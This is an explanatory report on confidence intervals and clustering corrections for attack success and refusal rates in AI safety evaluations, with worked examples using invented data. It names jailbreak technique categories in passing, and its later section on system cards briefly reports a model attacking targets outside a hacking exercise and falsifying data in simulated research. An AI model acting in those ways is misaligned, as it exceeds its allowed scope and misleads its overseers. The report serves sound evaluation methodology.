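# Clustered attack and refusal counts in AI safety evaluations: binomial confidence intervals and the Dirichlet-multinomial correction

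## Background: what a safety evaluation counts, and why prompts come in families

A safety evaluation tests how a language model handles requests it should refuse. Evaluators send prompts that ask for harmful content, often disguised to get past the model's training (a jailbreak), and count how often the model supplies it. A companion test counts how often the model refuses harmless prompts. Developers publish these results when they release a model, and readers use them to rank models. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 mishandled single-message harmful requests slightly more often than other recent Anthropic models, and that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

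A rate from a finite test is an estimate, so careful reports give a confidence interval for it. Evaluators usually produce test prompts in groups that share a template or method of attack, and if one prompt in a group gets past a model's safeguards, the others tend to as well. The counts therefore vary more from group to group than they would if prompts were independent. The usual binomial interval can then be too narrow, because it treats each prompt as a separate toss of the same coin. Statisticians use the Dirichlet-multinomial model to account for this extra variation in grouped counts.

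### From a response to a count

A safety evaluation counts attempts. Each attempt is one prompt and the model's single response to it, which a judge then labels. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and its response and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the number of ones divided by the number of attempts.

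The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, a classifier that flags unsafe text, or a second language model with written instructions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. About half used a named classifier and nearly half used a language model as judge; 18% searched for refusal phrases and 17% used human labels, often alongside another method.

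These judges disagree. In one example from Wan and colleagues, someone asks a model for fake news and gets a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that the story is false. A phrase search finds no refusal and counts the attack as a success, but a human reader may judge the response harmless. Wan and colleagues also ran eight judges on identical outputs. For the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one classifier, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a human annotator's labels.

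Many model judges return a score, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff at which an attempt counts as a success. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a judge model scored 20,812 attack–response pairs on a ten-point scale. Scores of 6 or more were coded as 1 and lower scores as 0, and the success rate was the average of these values. The cutoff can change the rate considerably. With one five-point judge, Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

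A refusal is a response in which the model declines to engage with the request. An attack can also fail because the model gives a harmless answer, so some evaluators count refusals and harmless answers separately. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) use three labels (refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance), giving three counts for any group of prompts. They also show why a refusal rate cannot be used to measure safety. On the benchmark OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts and answered 0.30% of the toxic ones harmfully, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and answered 29.71% harmfully. Across 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation. One benign prompt that Llama-3-8B refused asked for help with a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

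An evaluation must also specify how many responses each label covers. Some studies sample many responses to a prompt and count a success if any one of them is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate, for one published attack, that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. That rate measures something different from a rate over single responses. Here an attempt always means one response.

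### Where families come from

A prompt family is a group of test prompts that share a template, topic or attack type, so a model tends to respond to them similarly. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, shows how such families arise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) started with about 12,000 existing prompts and chose 264 as seeds, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime. They sent each seed unchanged to eight models to get a baseline. They then rewrote the seeds using known jailbreak techniques, including role play, unusual encodings and wrappers that require an answer in a fixed format, and sent the rewritten prompts to the same models.

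Maple and colleagues judge responses with a chain of automated steps. The chain checks for a refusal, decodes the response if it is in cipher, and gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives material help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Compared with human labels, the chain marked 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe responses as violations. Maple and colleagues point out that any margin of error they could have reported would have reflected only sampling variation, not the judge's mistakes. This is true of every confidence interval that treats the labels as correct.

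Their final analysis covers eleven attacks. Applying each one once to 264 seeds would make 2,904 prompts, but these would contain only 264 underlying requests and eleven ways of disguising them. An analyst can therefore group the prompts into families by seed, hazard or attack, and the choice matters. Averaged over the eight models, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and wrappers 32.8%, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. By hazard, the rates under attack ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7%. On average, then, the rates varied more by type of attack than by hazard, though a single model could show another pattern. Maple and colleagues cite the repeated reworking of a small set of seeds as a limitation when explaining why they do not yet publish each model's results by hazard.

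Prompts also come in families in benchmarks other than MLCommons's. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that benchmark prompts draw on a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety data sets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and describes the prompts in two common benchmarks, AdvBench and XSTest, as highly repetitive in structure. People who build attack benchmarks also tend to find a weakness and then write more prompts around it.

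Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for the resulting clusters. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Four prompt sets from Garak, a tool that probes models for security flaws, scored between 0.73 and 0.88. Three parts of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, were much less clustered, scoring between 0.61 and 0.66.

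Evaluators count outcomes, and prompts with similar wording may not have similar outcomes. In a second test, Llewellyn and colleagues fitted a model in which prompts with similar meanings share one probability of success, and used it to predict held-out results. Its average error was 4% to 73% smaller than that of methods that ignored the clusters. The test used four Garak sets and two small language models, so it is better evidence that similar prompts share outcomes than of how large the effect is in a current frontier model.

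Repeated runs of the same prompt form the most closely related families. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, and evaluators often send the same prompt several times. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports three runs for each pair of image and question. Kaur discusses an older case, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where the evaluators took five responses to each of 328 prompts. They had 1,640 responses, but the published figure counted prompts, and four of them had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, about half of the sampled responses went wrong. An evaluator learns less from five responses to one prompt than from single responses to five unrelated prompts.

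### Sampling variation and the binomial distribution

Suppose that evaluators test the same model twice, each time with fresh prompts of the same kind. The two counts will almost certainly differ, though the model has not changed. This is sampling variation. It is the reason for treating an observed attack success rate as an estimate of a true rate, the underlying probability that an attack succeeds. (Whether the true rate concerns only the prompts in the test or a wider population of prompts is a separate choice, with consequences for the interval.)

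The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over such repeated evaluations. A confidence interval is a range that the evaluator computes from the data by a fixed rule. The rule's coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the range contains the true value, so a rule for 95% intervals should have 95% coverage. The percentage describes the rule over many uses, since any single interval either contains the true value or misses it. If the rule has only 80% coverage, its intervals miss the true value one time in five instead of the expected one in twenty.

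To compute a standard error from a single evaluation, one needs a model of how the counts vary. The simplest is the binomial distribution. For n attempts, each with probability p of success, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. With ten attempts and a true rate of 12%, the chance of no success at all is 28%, of one success 38%, and of two 23%. An evaluator with so small a test could easily report 0% or 20%. The count has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)), and dividing by n gives the standard error of the rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 12% this comes to 3.2 percentage points for 100 attempts and 1.6 for 400. Four times the attempts halve the error.

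Beyer and colleagues apply this model to jailbreaks. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the estimated success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They say the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The binomial distribution assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that, given p, the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Both assumptions are less plausible when prompts come in families. If a role-play prompt succeeds, another prompt from the same template is more likely to succeed than one picked at random from the whole test.

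Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. They estimated each prompt's probability of success separately and found that the prompts did not share a common one. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random the output is, the spread of these probabilities changed markedly, while the overall rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. An overall rate can hide such differences in ordinary benchmarks too. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, but results varied widely between questions. On questions about the validity of logical arguments, results varied less between questions, but the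 answers to each question were less consistent.

If evaluators draw every prompt separately and at random from a large pool, the count is binomial even when the prompts have unequal chances, and p is the average chance over the pool. The count is no longer binomial when they draw prompts in groups whose members share a chance, because one unlucky draw can then add a whole group of prompts on which the model is weak.

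### Two invented models

The running example in this report uses invented data. Two models, A and B, are tested on the same 20 prompt families, with 25 attempts per family, so each model has 500 attempts. Every attempt uses a new variant of the family's prompt and gets one response, and the judge makes no mistakes. The table gives the number of successful attacks, so a lower count is better.

| Family | Model A (of 25) | Model B (of 25) |
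|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | 8 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 17 | 7 | 4 |
| 18 | 9 | 14 |
| 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 13 | 15 |
| **Total (of 500)** | **60** | **90** |

Attacks succeed in 12% of 500 attempts against A and 18% of 500 attempts against B. This six-point gap looks substantial, but A's successes are very unevenly spread across families. Families 16 to 20 account for 44 of the 60, and eight families have none. Replacing just one of the twenty families, number 1, with a second family like number 20 would have raised A's rate to 14.6%. B's successes are also concentrated in a few families, some of them the same as A's. The evaluators need to know whether A is safer than B, and how sure they can be.

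## Binomial intervals and how safety reports use them

Attacks succeeded in 60 of the 500 attempts against model A. If all the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, an evaluator could compute a confidence interval from those two numbers alone. Several formulas do this, and their results differ most when a test is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Safety evaluations often meet both conditions.

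### The Wald interval

The simplest formula takes the standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), and replaces the unknown true rate p with the observed rate p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of successes. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the Wald interval. It uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. For model A the standard error is 1.45 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 9.2% to 14.8%.

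The Wald formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If no attack succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, as though the evaluator had proved that attacks never work. If only a few succeed, the lower end can fall below zero, as it does for one, two or three successes in 25 attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in Wald intervals for real models on a 20-question benchmark (CLT stands for central limit theorem).

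### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps every value of p that would make the observed rate unsurprising. A value stays in if p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error uses p itself instead of the estimate. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

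[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The center of this interval is the rate after adding 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the data. This pulls the center slightly toward 50%, and the interval always stays between 0% and 100%. For A, the center is 12.3% and the interval runs from about 9.4% to 15.1%.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) calculated the interval directly from binomial probabilities instead of using the normal approximation. Their lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and their upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. For A, these limits are 9.3% and 15.2%. If the attempts are independent, the interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

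The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the evaluator believes about p before the test, and updates it with the data. The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Setting a = b = 1 makes every rate equally likely in advance. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the data, which is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, gives the posterior, another Beta distribution with a = k + 1 and b = n − k + 1. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of the posterior leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the model, p has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval, an interpretation that a 95% confidence interval does not allow.

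The table applies the four methods to all of A's attempts, and then to one of the eight families in which no attack on A succeeded.

| 95% interval | Model A, 60 of 500 | One family, 0 of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wald | 9.2% to 14.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 9.4% to 15.1% | 0% to 13.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9.3% to 15.2% | 0% to 13.7% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 9.4% to 15.1% | 0.1% to 13.2% |

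For the full test, the choice of formula moves each end by about a third of a point at most. For the single family it matters a great deal. Twenty-five failed attacks are compatible with a true rate of more than one in ten, and only the Wald interval hides this. (The Beta interval starts just above zero because it drops 2.5% from both sides. An evaluator who keeps the most probable 95% of values instead gets 0% to 10.9%.)

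### How well they cover when questions are independent

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), or 80,000 in all, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They repeated the whole exercise five times.

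With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Their coverage was even lower with fewer questions. Intervals from a simple bootstrap, which recomputes the rate on random resamples of the questions, also contained the true rate too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals tended to be too wide. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take a line or two of code.

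The simulation design favored the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Further simulations drew the true rates from other distributions but kept the uniform prior, and the Bayesian intervals still generally covered at least as well as the Wald intervals.

The 92.5% is also an average over all true rates, including many near 50%, where the Wald interval works well. But attack success rates on well-defended models are often close to zero. If the true rate is 2% and the evaluator makes 100 independent attempts, about 13% of such tests will have no successes, and each will produce a useless Wald interval from 0% to 0%. Calculated with the binomial formula, the Wald interval's coverage here is about 87%, compared with 95% for Wilson's.

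### How few prompts safety data sets contain

Safety data sets are small, usually 100 to 500 prompts, so the size of the test matters in practice. Beyer and colleagues argue this using the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they also used to calculate their range for 75 successes in 150 prompts. For an attack that works half the time, the interval runs from 39.8% to 60.2% with 100 prompts and from 45.5% to 54.5% with 500. Such a test could distinguish two attacks or two defenses only if they differed by a wide margin.

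Many researchers use only part of a data set. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little explanation of how they chose them. Twenty successes in 40 prompts give an interval from 33.8% to 66.2%. Samples are small partly because attacks can take a lot of computation. GCG, a common attack that searches for an effective string of text by trial and error, runs a model 256,000 times per prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues also concluded that some key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would be inconclusive at the usual 5% level if they rested on public data sets alone.

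They incorrectly say that the Clopper-Pearson interval comes from a uniform prior, though this doesn't affect the argument. Clopper and Pearson used no prior. A uniform prior leads to the Beta posterior above, which for 75 of 150 gives an interval of 42.1% to 57.9%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is 41.7% to 58.3%.

### What the better formulas leave alone

Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals correct problems that arise in small samples or when the proportion is near 0 or 1, but they still assume that attempts are independent. Each formula uses only the count k and the number of attempts n from the data, so it cannot account for clustering.

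All four intervals ignore how successes are spread across families. Model A's 60 successes fall mostly in five families, but the intervals would be the same if each of the twenty families had three, because the total would still be 60 of 500. An evaluator would have good reason to trust the 12% rate more in the evenly spread case, where replacing one family with a similar one would hardly change it. The Clopper-Pearson interval is also called the "exact binomial interval" because it is calculated exactly from the binomial model, so its coverage is not guaranteed if that model is wrong. In a separate experiment with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that every interval that ignored the clusters fell short of its intended coverage.

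Enlarging the test with more variants of the same twenty prompts would not fix this either. All four intervals would become narrower, and the Wald interval would agree more closely with the others, but the test would include no new kinds of attack.

### What safety reports quote

Many rates in recent safety reports have no interval, and when publishers do give one, they often do not name the method next to it. Beyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on jailbreaks and refusals rarely includes uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues, who looked at language-model evaluations in general, found that reported error bars usually rely on the central limit theorem, and they cite several works that use or recommend the Wald formula. Binomial intervals are therefore a common default among those who report uncertainty, but in safety work that group may be a minority.

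Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins for many of its rates. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful single-message requests. Neither the table nor its caption defines the ±, so it could be one standard error or a 95% interval. The margins resemble Wald intervals in some ways. They are symmetric, one in the child-safety tests extends above 100% (99.90% ± 0.15%), and results of exactly 0% or 100% in these tables have no margin. But a standard error that allowed for clusters would also have these features.

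The sizes of the margins are a better clue to how they were calculated. For Claude Opus 5 the corresponding figure is 96.34% (± 0.16%). If both margins came from the plain binomial formula, the Opus 5 test must have included about 15 times as many responses as the Fable 5.1 test. Anthropic pools results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, which could perhaps double the number of responses but would not explain a fifteenfold difference. Either the two tests differed greatly in size for some other reason, or the margins reflect something besides binomial variation.

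Anthropic describes the models' results in long child-safety conversations as within the margin of error of one another, with Fable 5.1 at 84% (± 6%) and Claude Mythos 5 at 89% (± 5%). Whether that is right depends partly on how the company counted related conversations. Another set of tests in the card, on influence operations, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, which a binomial interval would treat as 160 independent attempts.

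OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives confidence intervals for some results but not others. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, it reports the share that the model refused with 95% confidence intervals, but its description of the test does not name a formula. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so prompts by the same attacker may well succeed or fail together. A table of harmful outcomes in simulated office work gives rates of 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without intervals. OpenAI also dismisses a worse result on hateful images as not statistically significant, without naming the test. In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI reports refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol, also without intervals.

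OpenAI's card also reports outside testers' results as plain counts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. It saw them in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Readers can use these counts to calculate whichever interval they prefer. For 2 of 500, the Wald formula gives −0.2% to 1.0%, which includes impossible negative rates, and Wilson's gives 0.1% to 1.4%. Both calculations assume 500 independent attempts, which is doubtful if many samples started from the same scenario.

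A second set of counts suits the binomial model better. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. If the runs were independent and the setup did not change, Astra had the same chance of falsifying data in each run, and Wilson's interval of 0.11% to 0.27% is a reasonable estimate of that chance, though only for this task.

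In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. They report binomial standard errors for the share of forecasts that got the direction of change right (92% for their method and 54% for the comparison method), not for the misbehavior rates. A bar of one standard error on each side has roughly 68% coverage, not 95%. Before comparing misbehavior rates as ratios, they replace K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1) to avoid dividing by zero. This is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior.

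*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents, explains its intervals most fully. It uses a bootstrap that resamples whole test cases instead of single queries, to avoid assuming that queries from the same case are independent. The paper presents the intervals as a description of variation across the benchmark's cases, not as formal tests of which model is better.

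The effect of resampling cases depends on how many queries each case has. In the multiple-choice test of attacks that control which experiences an agent remembers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave in on 68.9% of 132 queries, essentially one per case. Resampling makes little difference there: Pan and colleagues' bootstrap interval is 60.9% to 76.7%, and the Wald formula gives 61.0% to 76.8%. The cases are also related, since all 1,016 came from 235 families of scenarios. GPT-5.6-Luna's average over five kinds of attack has a published interval of 64.5% to 70.1%. That is about as wide as it would be if the five sets of cases were independent, even though cases in different sets can come from the same family.

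## How clustering reduces the information in the counts

If every attack on model A had an independent 12% chance of success, the number of successes in a family of 25 attempts would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 3 and a variance of 25 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 2.64. About 4% of families would have no successes, so a set of twenty would contain fewer than one such family on average, but model A has eight. The variance of its family counts is 15.4, or 5.8 times the binomial value. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion.

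Clustering causes the overdispersion. Across all pairs of a successful attack on A and another attempt from the same family, the other attempt also succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 12% for all attempts in the test. A family's first few results therefore partly predict the rest.

### Deriving the design effect

Suppose a test has K families of m attempts each, for a total of n = Km attempts. Each attempt is scored 1 if it succeeds, with probability p, and 0 otherwise, so its outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different terms. If the attempts are independent, these covariances are zero, and the observed rate has the binomial variance p(1 − p)/n.

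Now let two attempts in the same family have covariance ρσ², where ρ is the intraclass correlation, and let attempts in different families have none. A family contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its count is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The K family counts are independent of one another, so their variances add up to nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² turns the total into a rate, whose variance is

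Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term on the right, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, D. It equals 1 when attempts within a family are uncorrelated, so the binomial formula holds, and rises to m when they are perfectly correlated, so a whole family provides only as much information as one attempt.

One can also express ρ in terms of the families' own success rates. Let family i have a success probability pᵢ, and let its attempts be independent once pᵢ is fixed. The chance that two attempts from one family both succeed is then the average of pᵢ², which equals p² + Var(pᵢ). Subtracting p² leaves a covariance of Var(pᵢ), and therefore

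ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

In other words, ρ is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between families.

The design effect comes from survey sampling. Interviewers save travel time by visiting several households in one district, but neighbors tend to resemble each other. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish defined the design effect as the actual sampling variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. The foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) derives 1 + (m − 1)ρ from the covariances in much the same way as above.

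Families often differ in size. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, made the same assumptions about variance and covariance but allowed clusters of unequal size. If every attempt counts equally, their result replaces m with Σmᵢ²/n, an average that gives large families more weight. For ten families of 5 attempts and ten of 45, with ρ = 0.2, the plain average size of 25 would give a design effect of 5.8, but the weighted average is 41 and the correct design effect is 9. An evaluator who writes many variants of a few prompts therefore loses more information than a calculation from the plain average would show.

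### Estimating the correlation for model A

Analysis of variance estimates ρ by comparing the variation between families with the variation inside them. Let kᵢ be the number of successes in family i and k the total. For model A, k = 60 and the squares of the twenty counts add up to 472. The between-family mean square is

(Σkᵢ²/m − k²/n) / (K − 1) = (18.88 − 7.2) / 19 = 0.615

and the within-family mean square is

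(k − Σkᵢ²/m) / (n − K) = (60 − 18.88) / 480 = 0.0857

If the attempts were independent, both quantities would estimate p(1 − p), which is about 0.106 for A, and they would differ only by chance. Here the between-family figure is seven times the other. In a clustered test, the within-family mean square estimates the variance inside families, while the between-family mean square estimates that variance plus m times Var(pᵢ). Solving for the share that lies between families gives

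ρ = (0.615 − 0.0857) / (0.615 + 24 × 0.0857) = 0.198

The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.198, or about 5.75, close to the simple ratio of variances at the start of this section. The standard error of A's rate rises by a factor of √5.75, from 1.45 to about 3.5 percentage points.

Twenty families are too few to estimate ρ precisely. Removing family 20, in which 13 of 25 attacks succeeded, lowers the estimate from 0.198 to 0.150 and the design effect from 5.75 to 4.6. When the true correlation is close to zero, the between-family mean square can be smaller than the within-family mean square by chance. The estimate of ρ is then negative, and analysts usually replace it with zero.

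An evaluator can also get the standard error without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. Miller starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

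Here s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions that share a cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula works with clusters of any size and does not assume they all have the same correlation. For model A it gives 3.4 points, slightly below the 3.5 from analysis of variance, mainly because Miller's formula does not correct for having only 20 families. Miller also recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which for A would be "500 attempts in 20 families."

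### The cost in coverage and sample size

A nominal 95% binomial interval extends 1.96 binomial standard errors to each side of the estimate. Under a design effect D, the actual standard error is √D times as large, so the interval extends only 1.96/√D actual standard errors. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the interval's real coverage is

2Φ(1.96/√D) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Coverage falls to about 83% at D = 2, 67% at D = 4 and 58% at D = 5.8. For a test like A's, then, the binomial interval would miss the true rate about two times in five instead of one in twenty. (The true rate here is the rate over the wider population of families from which the twenty came.)

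Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the rate equally well. For A this is 500/5.75, or about 87. Written out in full, the effective sample size is

n/D = Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ, which is about 101 for twenty families with A's correlation. Adding more variants of the same twenty prompts therefore can't give A's test more information than about 101 independent attempts would, and it already has the equivalent of 87. The table compares A's test with other designs, assuming that ρ stays at 0.198.

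| Families | Attempts per family | Total attempts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 5.75 | 87 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20.6 | 97 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 279 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

Increasing the attempts from 500 to 2,000 on the same families would add the equivalent of only ten independent attempts, while halving the binomial interval's width and lowering its coverage to about 33%. Spreading the original 500 attempts over 100 families would more than triple the effective sample size without more model responses, although someone would have to write 80 new families.

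The effective sample size is useful for planning, but evaluators should be careful about putting it into a binomial formula. Kaur points out that it is usually not a whole number, while the Clopper-Pearson interval needs a whole number of independent trials. The design effect also describes only the variance, but clustering changes the rest of the distribution. Clustering raises the chance that a test finds no successes, because a few safe families can account for many of the attempts. Finding no successes on clustered prompts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding none on independent prompts. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval together with one that models the dependence directly, such as a beta-binomial interval.

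### Clustering in capability benchmarks

To guess how much clustering a new test will have, an evaluator should use ρ from earlier tests rather than the design effect, which also depends on family size. Kish and colleagues make this argument for surveys and call ρ the more "portable" measure. In one of their examples, a design effect of 5.9 with 50 people per cluster corresponds to a ρ of 0.10. Model A has almost the same design effect with half as many attempts per family, so its ρ is about twice as high. Across eight fertility surveys, Kish and colleagues usually found ρ between 0 and 0.2, but its values for different questions in the same survey could differ by a factor of 100. Likewise, attack successes and refusals may cluster differently on the same prompts.

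In tests of what language models can do, the highest measured values of ρ come from families whose members are nearly identical. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and treated the five runs of a problem as a family. In the 14 models that they could compare fairly, the median ρ was 0.74, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. With five runs per problem, the design effect implies that a binomial interval should be √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 times as wide to allow for new problems. Their bootstrap, which resampled problems and then runs, gave 2.05. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably make runs of the same problem less alike.

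New variants of one template can be almost as repetitive as new runs of one prompt. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each grade-school math question. For a small math model, ρ between versions of the same template was also about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

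Qiu also used these data to test how well the design effect predicts the spread of scores. For ten versions of each of ten templates, the predicted standard deviation is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times that of the 100-template test, but the measured ratio on questions held back for the check was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template test used up a large part of a limited supply, which made its scores unusually stable and raised the ratio. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction rose to 3.49.

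Correlations are lower in families whose items are less closely related. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found that the median share of variance between repositories was only 0.034 across 129 submitted systems. It fell to 0.012 after an adjustment for task difficulty. Most systems had values between 0.007 and 0.073, so a ρ from one model may not suit another even on identical tasks.

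Miller's comparisons of clustered and ordinary standard errors, which used Anthropic models, fall between these extremes. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has about three. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3 and 1.2. On MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of the same question.

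*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, reports figures much like model A's. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models, and found a ρ of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

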